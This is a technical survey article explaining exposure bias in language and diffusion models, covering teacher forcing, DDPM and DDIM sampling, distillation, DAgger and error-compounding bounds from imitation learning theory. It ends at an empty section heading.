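# Exposure bias and covariate shift in generative models that work step by step

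## How step-by-step generators are trained and run

Exposure bias is a mismatch between the inputs a generative model receives during training and the inputs it receives in use. It arises in models that build their output in steps and feed the result of each step into the next. Language models write text one small piece at a time, diffusion models make pictures by repeatedly removing a little noise from an image, and some video models generate a clip frame by frame. During training, engineers usually give such a model correct intermediate results. In use, the model has only its own results, including any mistakes. Researchers disagree about how much harm this mismatch does.

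A trajectory is the sequence of intermediate states that leads to one output, and the horizon is its number of steps. A rollout is a trajectory in which each step takes the model's own previous output as input.

### Text, one token at a time

A language model takes the text so far, the prefix, and gives a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. To train one, engineers take real documents and adjust the model so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually follows each prefix. For a document with tokens w_1 to w_T, they minimise

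L = −[log p(w_1) + log p(w_2 | w_1) + … + log p(w_T | w_1, …, w_{T−1})]

Every prefix in this sum comes from the document. Suppose the document contains "the road was closed" and the model gives "river" a higher probability than "road" after "the". The loss goes up, but the next prediction still starts from "the road". Training each step on correct earlier states instead of the model's own is called teacher forcing.

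Schmidt (2019), in *Generalization in Generation*, pointed out that training a model to predict each word from the real words before it follows directly from the goal of making real documents as probable as possible. A document's probability is the product of the probabilities of each word given the words that precede it in that document, so no other prefix appears in the formula.

To generate text, the model computes probabilities for the next token. A program picks one, either the most probable or a random draw according to the probabilities, and appends it to the prefix. The process then repeats, so from the second step on, the model conditions on its own output. If the program picks "river" where "road" would be correct, "river" stays in the prefix.

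That text will nearly always be new to the model. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, put a typical vocabulary at ten thousand words or more and a typical sentence at ten to thirty words, so even a ten-word sentence has at least 10^40 possible word sequences. Novelty alone is harmless, because new human documents also consist mostly of prefixes absent from training, and language models cope with those. Generated prefixes are a problem only if they differ systematically from human ones and the model's predictions get worse when they do.

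### Images, by repeated denoising

Diffusion models start from the opposite end, with a process that destroys images. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the recipe that most later work builds on, usually under the abbreviation DDPM. Take a clean image x_0. At each of T steps, shrink it slightly and add a little Gaussian noise, with the amount of noise at step t fixed in advance by a number β_t. Write α_t = 1 − β_t, and let ᾱ_t be the product of all the α's up to step t. The noisy image at any step then has a closed form:

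x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

Here ε is noise, drawn independently from a standard normal distribution for each pixel value. The formula lets a program compute the image at any noise level from the clean image without simulating the steps in between.

Ho and colleagues used T = 1,000 and increased β_t linearly from 0.0001 to 0.02. With these values, at step 100 the image has weight 0.95 and the noise 0.32, so the picture is grainy but clear. At step 500 the weights are 0.28 and 0.96. At step 1,000 the image's weight is about 0.006, so almost nothing of it remains.

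A neural network ε_θ, where θ stands for its adjustable weights, then learns to estimate the noise from the noisy image and the step number. The loss is the average squared error of that estimate:

L = E ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖²

One could also train the network to estimate the clean image directly, but Ho and colleagues tried this early on and got worse images. One reason to prefer noise as the target, according to the survey *Generative Models* (2026), is that noise has the same simple distribution at every step, whereas recovering a whole image from a nearly destroyed one is much harder.

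*Input Perturbation Reduces Exposure Bias in Diffusion Models* (Ning, Sangineto and colleagues, 2023) presents training and sampling as two short algorithms that readers can compare line by line. A hat over a symbol marks anything the model generated.

| Line | Training | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repeat: | Draw x̂_T as pure noise |
| 2 | Draw a real image x_0, a random step t and noise ε | For t = T, T − 1, …, 1: |
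| 3 | Compute x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε | Draw fresh noise z (at t = 1, set z = 0) |
| 4 | Adjust θ to reduce ‖ε − ε_θ(**x_t**, t)‖² | x̂_{t−1} = (1/√α_t) · [x̂_t − (1 − α_t)/√(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ(**x̂_t**, t)] + σ_t · z |
| 5 | Until the loss stops improving | End of loop |
| 6 | | Return x̂_0 |

In line 4, the network's input differs between training and sampling, but its weights and the step number are the same. In training, the network receives x_t, a mixture of a real image and real noise in exactly the right proportions. In sampling, it receives x̂_t, the output of line 4 on the previous pass, which includes any error the network made there.

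Training also never runs a chain of steps. Each pass scores one estimate for one image at one noise level, so the loss doesn't measure how an error at step 600 affects step 599. In the original setup, sampling makes a thousand such estimates in a row.

The mismatch is almost absent at the start of sampling. Ho and colleagues calculated that their fully noised images differ from pure noise by only about 0.00001 bits per pixel value, so the network's first input in sampling looks just like its training inputs at that noise level. Any sizeable mismatch must develop during the later denoising steps.

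### Samplers with and without fresh noise

The term σ_t · z in line 4 adds new randomness at every step, which makes the sampler stochastic. It is optional. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, noticed that the training loss depends only on how noisy x_t is relative to x_0, and not on how x_t relates to x_{t−1}. A whole family of sampling procedures therefore fits the same trained network. In the notation used above, with x̃_0 for the network's current estimate of the clean image, their update is

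x̂_{t−1} = √ᾱ_{t−1} · x̃_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_{t−1} − σ_t²) · ε_θ(x̂_t, t) + σ_t · z

where x̃_0 = (x̂_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ(x̂_t, t)) / √ᾱ_t.

*Lecture Notes in Probabilistic Diffusion Models* (2023) splits each sampling step into three parts. The sampler first estimates the finished image, then steps back from it towards the current noisy state, since a single estimate from heavy noise is rough, and finally adds noise of size σ_t. One choice of σ_t gives the DDPM sampler. Setting σ_t = 0 removes the added noise and gives a deterministic sampler, which Song and colleagues called DDIM. The starting noise is then the only source of randomness and uniquely determines the final image, a property that *Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (2026) uses.

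DDIM can also skip steps. *MAGiDiff* (2026), which applies diffusion to images of the Sun's magnetic field, describes a typical reduction from 1,000 steps to about 50. Song and colleagues reported good samples 10 to 50 times faster than with DDPM. They also found that runs of different lengths starting from the same noise produce images with the same broad features, which doesn't happen with DDPM.

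Skipping steps introduces its own error. Song and colleagues showed that a DDIM step closely resembles a step of Euler's method, which approximates a curve with short straight segments. Longer segments follow the curve less closely, so a deterministic run with few steps can go wrong even with a near-perfect network. This error is distinct from the one that comes from feeding the network its own output. Dropping the fresh noise doesn't remove that second error, because the model still produces x̂_t.

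The choice of sampler affects how researchers can study drift. If the sampler is deterministic, they can start two models from the same noise and compare them state by state. A stochastic sampler makes even two runs of the same model differ, so researchers have to reuse the same random draws or compare large sets of outputs.

### Teachers and students

Distillation means training one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs or the output distribution of another, the teacher. The student is often smaller or takes fewer steps, so it needs less compute to run. For a language model, the teacher supplies a full set of next-token probabilities and the student learns to match them. For diffusion, Ning and colleagues mention a 2022 method by Salimans and Ho that distils the network into a series of new ones that need fewer and fewer sampling steps, but this requires training several networks.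 In "teacher forcing", "teacher" refers instead to the correct training signal, and no second model is needed.

A student needs states to practise on, and they can come from two places. Off-policy training uses states from the data or from the teacher: human text, text the teacher wrote, real images with noise added, or points along the teacher's own denoising trajectory. In on-policy training the student runs first, and the teacher then gives its answer at the states where the student ended up. ("Policy" is a term from reinforcement learning for a rule that maps states to actions.)

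Off-policy training takes less compute because engineers can compute the teacher's states once and store them. But it has the same problem as teacher forcing. A student that imitates its teacher imperfectly will leave the teacher's trajectory at some point, and its training included no examples of what to do from there.

Unlike a fixed set of documents, a teacher model can give next-word probabilities for any prefix. If the text reads "Paris is the capital of France" and the student has written "Paris is the largest", the document can't supply a next word, but a teacher can. Its probabilities may be poor when the prefix is badly garbled, because the teacher also learned from ordinary text and such a prefix may lie as far outside its training data as outside the student's.

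Robotics and control researchers knew about this problem long before language modellers did. Behaviour cloning trains a learner to copy an expert's actions in the states the expert visited. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) showed that teacher forcing is behaviour cloning with a particular loss, with prefixes as states and next tokens as actions. The DAgger algorithm, the classic on-policy remedy, collects the states the learner visits and gets the expert's action for each one.

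### Exposure bias, covariate shift and error compounding

Arora and colleagues give the most exact statement of the mismatch. Let ℓ(s) be the model's error in state s, measured against an ideal oracle that knows the correct probabilities for the next token. Then

training error = Σ_t E[ℓ(s)], with s drawn from the states the oracle reaches at step t

generation error = Σ_t E[ℓ(s)], with s drawn from the states the model reaches at step t

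The function ℓ is identical in the two lines. Only the states differ.

Covariate shift is the general statistical name for such a difference between the inputs in training and the inputs in use. It has many causes. A classifier that learned from daytime photographs meets it at night, and a language model meets it when a user writes in an unfamiliar dialect. Exposure bias is the case in which the model brings the shift about itself, because it trained on correct or teacher-made states and runs on its own. (*Generative Models* also speaks of covariate shift between early and late noise levels within diffusion training, which is a separate matter.)

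A mismatch between the prefixes a model sees in training and those it generates may cause errors to compound, meaning that early mistakes make later steps worse than they would otherwise have been. Even without compounding, errors add up over a long trajectory, so a model that makes one error per hundred tokens makes ten in a thousand. If a model writes a wrong birth year in the second line of a biography, its prefix now contains an error, which the training documents mostly lacked, so the mismatch is present. The error compounds if the model then invents a school, a war record and a marriage to fit the year, but not if the rest of the biography is as accurate as it would otherwise have been.

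Authors often treat the two ideas as one. *Beyond Error Propagation in Neural Machine Translation* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2018) calls them "two different concepts" and uses "error propagation" for the second. Schmidt went further and wrote that teacher forcing is the cause of exposure bias "if any". He argued that a model with enough capacity could match the training distribution perfectly under teacher forcing, so its own prefixes would look just like real ones and there would be no gap. This is correct, and it shows that exposure bias depends on the model's imperfections. But real models are imperfect, and the argument doesn't establish how much a small imperfection degrades the output over a long sequence, which depends on how errors grow with length.

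Williams and Zipser (1989) named teacher forcing in *A Learning Algorithm for Continually Running Fully Recurrent Neural Networks*, a paper on recurrent networks, whose outputs feed back in as inputs. In a sentence quoted in Machine Learning Mastery's *What is Teacher Forcing for Recurrent Neural Networks?*, they describe replacing a unit's actual output with the correct signal as a trick already in frequent use. Pearlmutter (1988) had credited them with the technique in *Learning State Space Trajectories in Recurrent Neural Networks*, a report dated 31 December 1988, and noted their finding that it made learning radically faster.

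In June 2015, Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues warned in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* that an early mistake can put a network into a state unlike any from its training, where it easily makes more mistakes. They proposed mixing the model's own tokens into training. That November, Ranzato and colleagues named the discrepancy between training and generation "exposure bias", because during training the model is exposed only to real data and never to its own predictions. In 2023, Ning and colleagues applied the term to diffusion models, based on the two line 4s in the table above, and said nobody had yet investigated the problem in those models.

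### Three measures of difference

KL divergence compares two probability distributions p and q over the same outcomes:

KL(p‖q) = Σ_x p(x) · log(p(x)/q(x))

The KL divergence KL(p‖q) is zero when p and q are equal and grows as q gives too little probability to things that p makes likely. Its value depends on the order of the two distributions. Suppose a teacher gives two possible next words probability 0.5 each, and a student gives them 0.9 and 0.1. With natural logarithms, KL(teacher‖student) is 0.51 and KL(student‖teacher) is 0.37. The first penalizes a student for giving low probability to a word the teacher makes likely, and the penalty grows without limit as the student's probability goes to zero. The second penalizes a student for giving high probability to a word the teacher makes unlikely. The language-model loss and the diffusion loss are both based on KL divergences. Arora and colleagues'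 ℓ(s) is the KL divergence from the oracle's next-token distribution to the model's. Ho and colleagues started from KL divergences between Gaussian denoising steps. For two Gaussians with the same variance σ² and means μ_1 and μ_2, the KL divergence is ‖μ_1 − μ_2‖²/(2σ²), which gives the squared error in the diffusion loss.

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It runs from 0 to 1 and is the same whichever distribution comes first. In the example it is 0.4, the gap between 0.9 and 0.5. It is useful for reasoning about mistakes because it limits how much more likely an unwanted event can be under one distribution than under the other. By Pinsker's inequality, total variation is at most √(KL/2), so a small KL divergence in either direction guarantees a small total variation.

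For images, where nobody can write down the true distribution, researchers mostly use the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. They run a set of real and a set of generated images through Inception, a network built to classify photographs, and record its internal features. They then summarise each set by the mean μ and covariance Σ of those features and compute

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^{1/2})

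with r for real and g for generated. Lower is better. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs, Ho and colleagues scored 3.17 with the plain squared-error loss above, against 13.51 when they kept the weights on each step that the underlying theory prescribes. The score also depends on the yardstick. The 3.17 compares generated images with the training set, as is customary, and against the held-out test set the same model scored 5.24. And FID looks only at finished images in bulk. A student can earn a good FID while turning each starting noise into a different picture from its teacher's, so a good score is no evidence that the student stayed on the teacher's trajectory.

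## When small errors per step grow with length

The damage that a small error rate per step does to a long output depends mostly on what happens after the first mistake. Suppose the teacher always follows one correct path, and a student on that path leaves it with probability ε = 0.001 at each step. Over T = 1,000 steps, a student that can never return spends about 368 steps off the path on average. If it returns with probability 0.1 at each step, the average is about 10. If each mistake affects only the step on which it happens, the average is 1.

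The teacher-forced error is one wrong step in a thousand in all three cases, because teacher forcing scores the student only on the correct path. The expected number of steps off the path grows very differently with length:

| Steps T | Never returns | Returns with probability 0.1 per step | Each slip costs one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 368 | 9.8 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 9,001 | 99 | 10 |

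A student that never returns to the path has slipped by step t with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^t, and adding this up over all steps gives the figures in the table. The expected number of steps off the path grows almost quadratically at first, from 4.9 for 100 steps to 18.8 for 200. Later the growth becomes nearly linear, because the number of steps off the path can't exceed the total number of steps. A student that returns with probability 0.1 at each step is off the path about ε/(ε + 0.1) of the time, a little under 1% of steps, however long the trajectory gets.

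### The quadratic bound and its two factors of T

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out the general form of the worst case for behaviour cloning. Researchers in imitation learning call the teacher an expert. Suppose each action costs between 0 and 1, and let J be the expected total cost of a trajectory. Let ε be the student's average error rate in the states that the expert visits. For a deterministic expert, which always takes the same action in a given state,

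J(student) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

The proof follows the student up to its first mistake. Until then, the student has acted exactly as the expert would, so it is still among the expert's states and the error rate from training applies. If ε_t is the error rate at step t, the chance that the first mistake has happened by step t is at most ε_1 + … + ε_t, which is at most Tε. The student's cost at step t equals the expert's if it has made no mistake, and is at most 1 higher if it has. The expected extra cost at each step is therefore at most Tε, and the total over T steps is at most T²ε.

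One factor of T comes from the chance of having made a mistake, which rises with every step. The other comes from the number of later steps the mistake affects. Ordinary supervised training doesn't limit that number, so the proof has to assume the worst case, in which the mistake adds loss at every remaining step.

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) give a shorter, informal argument for the same rate in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*. With a constant error rate ε, the first mistake falls on step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) and spoils that step and all later ones, T − t + 1 in total. Summed over t, the expected number of spoiled steps grows no faster than the smaller of T and T²ε. For the chain above, this sum is the same 368, whereas T²ε is 1,000, so at that length the quadratic bound is no better than the trivial bound T.

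A student can come close to the worst case. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen from 2006 in which a model learns to predict the next output from the previous correct one, with error rate ε. When it runs on its own outputs, the expected number of mistakes is

T/2 − [1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)]/(4ε) + 1/2

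With ε = 0.001 and T = 1,000, this comes to about 284. The formula applies to a chain of two-valued outputs in which one error makes the outputs wrong until another error reverses it, so in the long run the model is wrong half the time.

Ross and Bagnell gave an example with quadratic growth, but Rajaraman and colleagues noticed that behaviour cloning performs perfectly in it after seeing a single expert trajectory. The example assumes that the student has error rate ε, an error that training would have removed in that environment. The bound limits the harm from a given ε, but it doesn't determine how large ε is after training on a given amount of data, which also matters a good deal.

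### DAgger

Ross and Bagnell's 2010 paper already had methods in which the student gradually takes over from the expert during training. Ross and colleagues replaced them with a simpler procedure, DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Let the expert act, and record the states it visits and the actions it takes there.
2. Train a student on this dataset by ordinary supervised learning.
3. Let the student act for T steps, several times over, and record the states it reaches.
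4. Ask the expert what it would do in each of those states. The student's actions determine where the trajectory goes, and the expert's actions serve as the training targets.
5. Add the new pairs to all the earlier ones and train the next student on the whole collection.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for N rounds, then keep the student that does best on validation trajectories.

In step 3, the expert can take some of the actions, because an early student makes many mistakes and reaches states that a better one never would. The theory only requires the expert's average share of control to shrink to zero over the rounds. In practice, Ross and colleagues found that the version in which the student takes full control from the second round often works best.

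Keeping all the old data matters for the proof because retraining on everything so far is a standard strategy in online learning, the theory of making repeated decisions against changing losses. Over many rounds, the strategy's average loss approaches that of the best single policy chosen in hindsight. Each round's loss is measured on the states visited by that round's student. So if the average is low, at least one student must have a low error rate on its own states, which behaviour cloning does not guarantee.

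A low error rate on one's own states leads to a bound that is linear in T. Let u be the largest extra cost that a single wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Then

J(student) ≤ J(expert) + uTε

where ε is now the error rate on the student's own states. To see why, compare a run in which the student acts for the first k steps and the expert for the rest with a run in which the student acts for one step fewer. The two differ only in who acts at step k. With probability ε_k the student's action differs from the expert's, and in that case the damage is at most u, because the expert handles everything after it. Going from a pure expert to a pure student takes T such changes, and each adds at most uε_k.

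Recoverability means that u stays small as T grows. In the chain, if the expert gets back on the path with probability 0.1 per step, u is 10 and the bound is 10 steps. If a slip affects only the step where it occurs, u is 1 and the bound is 1. If nobody can get back, u can be as large as T, and the bound grows quadratically again. Ross and colleagues point out that u is constant if the expert can return to its usual states in a few steps.

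After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, DAgger's full guarantee is an upper bound of J(expert) + uTε_N plus a constant, where ε_N is the error rate of the best available policy on all the states collected over N rounds. This error rate can be much larger than the ε of behaviour cloning, since a small student may be able to imitate the expert on the expert's path but not on both that path and its own detours. DAgger also needs an expert that can supply actions on demand, which is expensive with a human driver but not with the teacher model in on-policy distillation.

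In experiments, DAgger beat earlier methods at steering in the racing game Super Tux Kart and at playing Super Mario Bros. On a standard handwriting-recognition task, where the program labels a word letter by letter, DAgger matched the best results using a single greedy pass.

DAgger's ordinary training loss counts every disagreement with the expert equally. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, describe learning to drive near a cliff. Once the student drives straight off the edge, the expert is easy to imitate, because it goes straight during the fall. DAgger can therefore learn to drive off the cliff. Ross and Bagnell's replacement, AggreVaTe, lets the student act until a random step, tries some action there, hands control to the expert, and records the total cost of what follows. The student then learns to choose actions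 with a low future cost.

AggreVaTe has the opposite weakness. Suppose the expert takes a fast, narrow road between two cliffs that no available student can drive safely, while a longer safe road exists. The expert's future costs on the narrow road are low, so the student takes it and eventually falls. Ross and Bagnell attribute this failure to the expert being much better than any policy the student can represent, which is also normal when a small model learns from a large one.

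### Distance between whole outputs grows more slowly

The T² in these results concerns cost that accumulates along a trajectory. One can also compare the finished outputs as distributions. Let P be the teacher's distribution over whole sequences and Q the student's, with p and q for their next-token probabilities. Because a sequence's probability is a product over its tokens, the logarithm of P(y)/Q(y) is a sum over steps. Averaging that sum over sequences from the teacher gives the chain rule for KL divergence:

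KL(P‖Q) = Σ_t E[KL(p(·|prefix) ‖ q(·|prefix))], with prefixes drawn from the teacher

Because this is an equality, training on teacher prefixes to reduce the per-step KL reduces the KL between whole sequences by exactly the same amount, with no factor of T² and no correction for the student later running on its own prefixes.

Averaging over sequences from the student gives the mirror image:

KL(Q‖P) = Σ_t E[KL(q(·|prefix) ‖ p(·|prefix))], with prefixes drawn from the student

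*Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses this order and writes the objective as an average over the student's own samples.

In both identities, the prefixes come from the distribution named first in the divergence. Neither identity controls a quantity that combines teacher-first KL with student prefixes, such as Arora and colleagues' generation error. *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (2026) bounds the gap between the student's loss on its own prefixes and its loss on teacher prefixes. The bound is a weighted deviation on teacher prefixes plus a quadratic term, and it assumes that the two prefix distributions overlap.

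Total variation has a similar argument. Start from the teacher's sequences and swap in the student one step at a time. Let S_k be the distribution of sequences in which the teacher writes the first k tokens and the student writes the rest, so that S_T is P and S_0 is Q. In S_k and S_{k−1}, the first k − 1 tokens come from the teacher and everything after token k comes from the student. Only the author of token k differs. The distance between the two is at most the average total variation between teacher and student at step k on teacher prefixes, which we can again call ε_k. Adding the T distances gives

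TV(P, Q) ≤ ε_1 + … + ε_T = Tε

The same bound holds on student prefixes when the student comes first and the teacher second. *TV-Regulated OPD* (2026) proves this version for on-policy distillation and notes that small but persistent differences per token can still bring the sequence-level distance close to 1 in a long text.

In the chain, the student has a 0.63 probability of slipping at least once in 1,000 steps, whether or not it can return to the path. This probability is also the total variation distance between the student's and the teacher's distributions over trajectories. The distance is the same in the cases with 368, 10 and 1 steps off the path, so it can't explain why those counts differ.

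The bound on total variation does explain the second T in Ross and Bagnell's T²ε. If the total cost of a trajectory lies between 0 and C, the student's expected cost exceeds the teacher's by at most C times the total variation. When each step can cost up to 1, C is T and the bound is T²ε. When the whole output receives a single mark between 0 and 1, such as whether a proof is correct, C is 1 and the expected loss is at most Tε. For text, no general bound of this kind can be tighter than the total variation, because the largest drop in expected mark, over all possible ways of marking, equals the total variation exactly, as Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) point out in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*.

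*Backtracking When It Strays* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives a looser bound than it needs to. It assumes a per-step total variation of at most ε on teacher prefixes and derives a worst-case sequence-level total variation that grows as L²ε, where L is the number of reasoning steps. The proof swaps steps on student prefixes, where the assumption doesn't apply, and this introduces a ratio of probabilities that can become infinite. Swapping on teacher prefixes avoids the ratio and gives Lε. A later step in the same appendix uses L²ε as a lower bound on the divergence, which can't hold for long trajectories. The paper's experiments don't depend on this theorem. The number of disagreements between student and teacher, added up along the student's own rollout, can however grow quadratically, because each step can contribute as much as 1.

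The KL chain rule can give a tighter bound than Tε when the teacher is random. Suppose the average KL per token is 0.0001 and the text has 1,000 tokens. The sequence-level KL is then 0.1, and Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation to 0.22. Applying Pinsker to each token first gives up to 0.007 per token, which sums to 7 over the text, a useless bound because total variation can't exceed 1. At a fixed average KL per token, the chain rule bound grows with √T.

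### Behaviour cloning with the log loss

A bound for a given ε does not show how ε itself depends on length. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) studied this in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* for behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, which is also used to train language models. They asked how much worse than the expert the student performs after training on n expert trajectories.

Earlier theory first bounded the average error per step by roughly log|Π|/n, where |Π| is the number of policies the student could end up with and n is the number of training trajectories. It then multiplied this bound by T² to get quadratic growth. Both parts of the argument are correct, but together they give a looser bound than necessary. The per-step bound doesn't improve with T, even though a longer trajectory contains more examples, because the examples within one trajectory depend on one another.

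Foster and colleagues treat each trajectory as a single object. Minimising the log loss makes the expert's whole trajectories as probable as possible, as teacher forcing does for documents. Standard statistical results then show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the squared Hellinger distance between the student's and the expert's distributions over trajectories, Σ(√P − √Q)², is at most 2·log(|Π|/δ)/n. The trajectory length T does not appear in this bound.

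The remaining difficulty is the mismatch between the expert's states and the student's. For a deterministic expert, Foster and colleagues get round this by looking at the probability that student and expert disagree anywhere in a trajectory. This probability is the same whichever of the two is in control, because they visit the same states until the first disagreement, and after that it doesn't matter where they go. So it costs nothing to move from the expert's states to the student's. If R is the largest possible total reward, the student's expected shortfall is at most

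8R · log(2|Π|/δ)/n

With a million candidate policies, 10,000 trajectories and 95% confidence, this is 1.4% of R for trajectories of any length. For neural networks, a measure of complexity replaces log|Π|.

This is compatible with T²ε. If the chance of ever slipping stays fixed as trajectories get longer, the chance per step, ε, must fall in proportion to 1/T, so T²ε grows only linearly. The chain at the start held ε at 0.001 for every length, but ε need not stay constant for a student trained on longer trajectories.

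The result depends on parameter sharing, meaning that the student uses the same weights at every step, as transformers do. If each step has its own separate policy, there are T policies to learn from the same n trajectories, and log|Π| grows in proportion to T. The table shows the expected shortfall under the log loss up to constants and logarithmic factors, with Π_1 for the candidate policies of a single step:

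| Reward | Deterministic expert, shared weights | Deterministic expert, separate policy per step | Random expert, shared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total at most R, whatever the length | R·log\|Π\|/n | T·R·log\|Π_1\|/n | R·√(log\|Π\|/n) |
| Up to 1 per step | T·log\|Π\|/n | T²·log\|Π_1\|/n | T·√(log\|Π\|/n) |

A language model's teacher is random, so the last column applies to text. If the whole answer gets a single score, the number of trajectories the student needs to do well doesn't depend on length. If every token can raise or lower the score, the student needs on the order of T² trajectories, and Foster and colleagues proved that no method can avoid this in general, even if it can query the teacher. The number falls to order T if no single action can change the teacher's future reward by much, a condition close to recoverability.

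They also proved that, with shared weights and a student capable of representing the expert, interactive methods have no general advantage over behaviour cloning. On some problems, every algorithm has a shortfall of order T/n, even where recovery takes only one step. DAgger keeps its advantage when each step has its own policy, because u then replaces R in its bound. Rajaraman and colleagues had already shown that this advantage disappears without recoverability. In their construction, a student that reaches a state absent from its data doesn't know which action the expert would take or where any action leads. The quadratic rate holds even if the student can query the expert throughout training.

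Interaction can still help for a reason unrelated to length. Foster and colleagues built a two-step problem in which the expert's first action follows a very complicated random pattern, and its second action is easy to learn and can repair any first action. Behaviour cloning has to learn the complicated pattern, which takes a great deal of data. DAgger can do the first step badly and learn the repair from a handful of episodes.

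The experiments gave partial support. Foster and colleagues trained students to imitate experts at controlling a simulated two-legged walker (Walker2d) and playing the Atari game BeamRider, with trajectories of 50 to 500 steps, and rescaled rewards so that the expert scored at most 1. The students' shortfall from the expert hardly changed with length for the walker. It shrank for the Atari game, which Foster and colleagues attributed to longer trajectories containing more training examples, and grew slightly in a car-driving task they designed.

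Foster and colleagues' language experiment used strings of brackets. A small transformer with 6 layers had to complete a string so that every bracket closed in the right order, and a second transformer of the same design learned from its outputs. Here the shortfall did rise with length. They argue that longer strings demand a more complex model, and they found that a quantity based on the size of the expert's weights rose along with the shortfall. That fits the theory, since the bound allows log|Π| to grow. Still, errors grew with length in the experiment closest to text. That experiment also used an artificial language, and in all four environments the student had the same architecture as the expert.

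### When the student can't represent the teacher

Because the student had the same architecture as the expert, some setting of its weights could copy the expert exactly. In distillation, people usually give up this guarantee because they need a smaller student. The student is then misspecified, which means that no setting of its weights can reproduce the teacher.

Whether the factor of T returns depends on how one measures the student's unavoidable error. Foster and colleagues note that if the best student has a per-step error of ε_apx on the expert's states, behaviour cloning that simply counts errors can lose R·T·ε_apx. If the best student is close to the expert in chi-squared divergence over whole trajectories, the log loss still gives a bound without T. Chi-squared divergence is a much stricter measure, though, and becomes infinite if the student gives zero probability to something the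 expert might do.

Rohatgi and colleagues therefore used the squared Hellinger distance, which is always finite. They asked for a training method whose result satisfies

distance(trained student, teacher) ≤ C · distance(best possible student, teacher) + sampling error

where the sampling error vanishes as data grows. If C is a constant, length does no extra harm. They found that for ordinary next-token training C can grow in proportion to T, even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

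The log loss adds up over tokens, so it heavily penalizes rare failures. For example, one student might match the teacher on all but 1 in 2,300 texts of 1,000 tokens, and on that one give every token a tenth of the teacher's probability. Its loss on that text, relative to the teacher, is 1,000 × log 10, or about 2,300, so its average is about 1 per text. A second student that is slightly off everywhere can have the same average, though its outputs as a whole differ noticeably from the teacher's. Next-token training scores the two equally, even though the first is nearly always right. In longer texts, even rarer failures produce the same average loss.

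If ratios between teacher and student probabilities never exceed W, Rohatgi and colleagues prove that C for the plain log loss is about T·log W, with a further factor for the chance that training goes wrong. Without such a limit, C can be infinite. For distillation, they mix a very small share of the teacher's probability for each token into the student's during training, so that the loss stays finite even where the student gives a token zero probability. C then no longer depends on W and grows roughly in proportion to T. This method requires the teacher's probability for each token in the data.

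The ρ-estimator, a method from statistics, reduces C to a constant. It compares pairs of candidate students by the ratio of the probabilities they give to whole sequences, then picks the student that does best against its strongest rival. This requires solving a min-max problem over products of T ratios, which Rohatgi and colleagues consider impractical. The training data therefore contains enough information to avoid amplification by length, but nobody has an efficient general way to use it.

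They then proved that every next-token objective has the same limitation. For any procedure that fixes the student's behaviour one step at a time, using full knowledge of the teacher up to that step and of the student's own earlier steps, there is a teacher for which C is at least proportional to T. The theorem covers some interactive methods, including forward training, in which each step's policy trains on the states that the earlier policies reach. They left open whether other interactive methods can do better.

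The theorem is weaker in practice than it may sound, because the best possible student in the construction is at a distance of only 2^(−T) from the teacher. At T = 100, even a hundredfold amplification leaves an error of about 10^(−28). The construction also uses a separate policy for each step, unlike a transformer. Rohatgi and colleagues mention the exponentially small error and regard a stronger construction as an open question. The amplification under the plain log loss doesn't require such small errors.

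Other efficient algorithms don't seem able to stop C from growing with T either. For a simplified class of sequence models with fixed features, Rohatgi and colleagues showed that no polynomial-time algorithm can keep C much below some power of T, assuming that a problem used in cryptography (learning parities with noise) is hard. When there are only two possible tokens, though, learning blocks of K tokens at once reduces C to about T/K, with computing time that rises steeply with K. The hardness result doesn't apply when the learner can see the teacher's probabilities, so distillation may be easier than learning from text alone.

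### What the bounds assume

These results are all upper bounds or worst cases, and the bounds are often too loose to be useful for realistic models. A student with an average KL of 0.1 per token has a sequence-level KL of 100 on a 1,000-token answer, and none of the inequalities above gives a useful bound on its total variation from the teacher. The student's and teacher's distributions can be far apart and still produce answers of similar quality, because total variation includes harmless differences, such as a choice of synonym, as well as errors, such as a wrong number.

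Applying the chain rule here also assumes that the program samples tokens from the student's unmodified probabilities. If it always takes the most probable token, the outputs no longer follow Q, and a small KL in training doesn't limit their error in the same way.

Recoverability depends on the expert as well as the environment, because u measures what happens when the expert takes over from the state the student has reached. A skilled driver can usually steer back from the edge of the road. Whether a language model acting as the expert can recover a badly derailed argument is an empirical question, and u would be large if the model continued the error.

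In the arguments for a deterministic expert, the student either does exactly what the expert does or makes an error, which suits tokens and joystick buttons. But in an image, every pixel value is slightly off after the first denoising step. If two deterministic samplers start from the same noise and produce images that differ imperceptibly, the total variation distance between their outputs, given that noise, is still 1. Bounds for diffusion models therefore start from the size of the error in the network's noise estimate, and growth with length depends on whether later steps amplify or shrink earlier differences.

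## Drift in text generation and the first attempts to train it away

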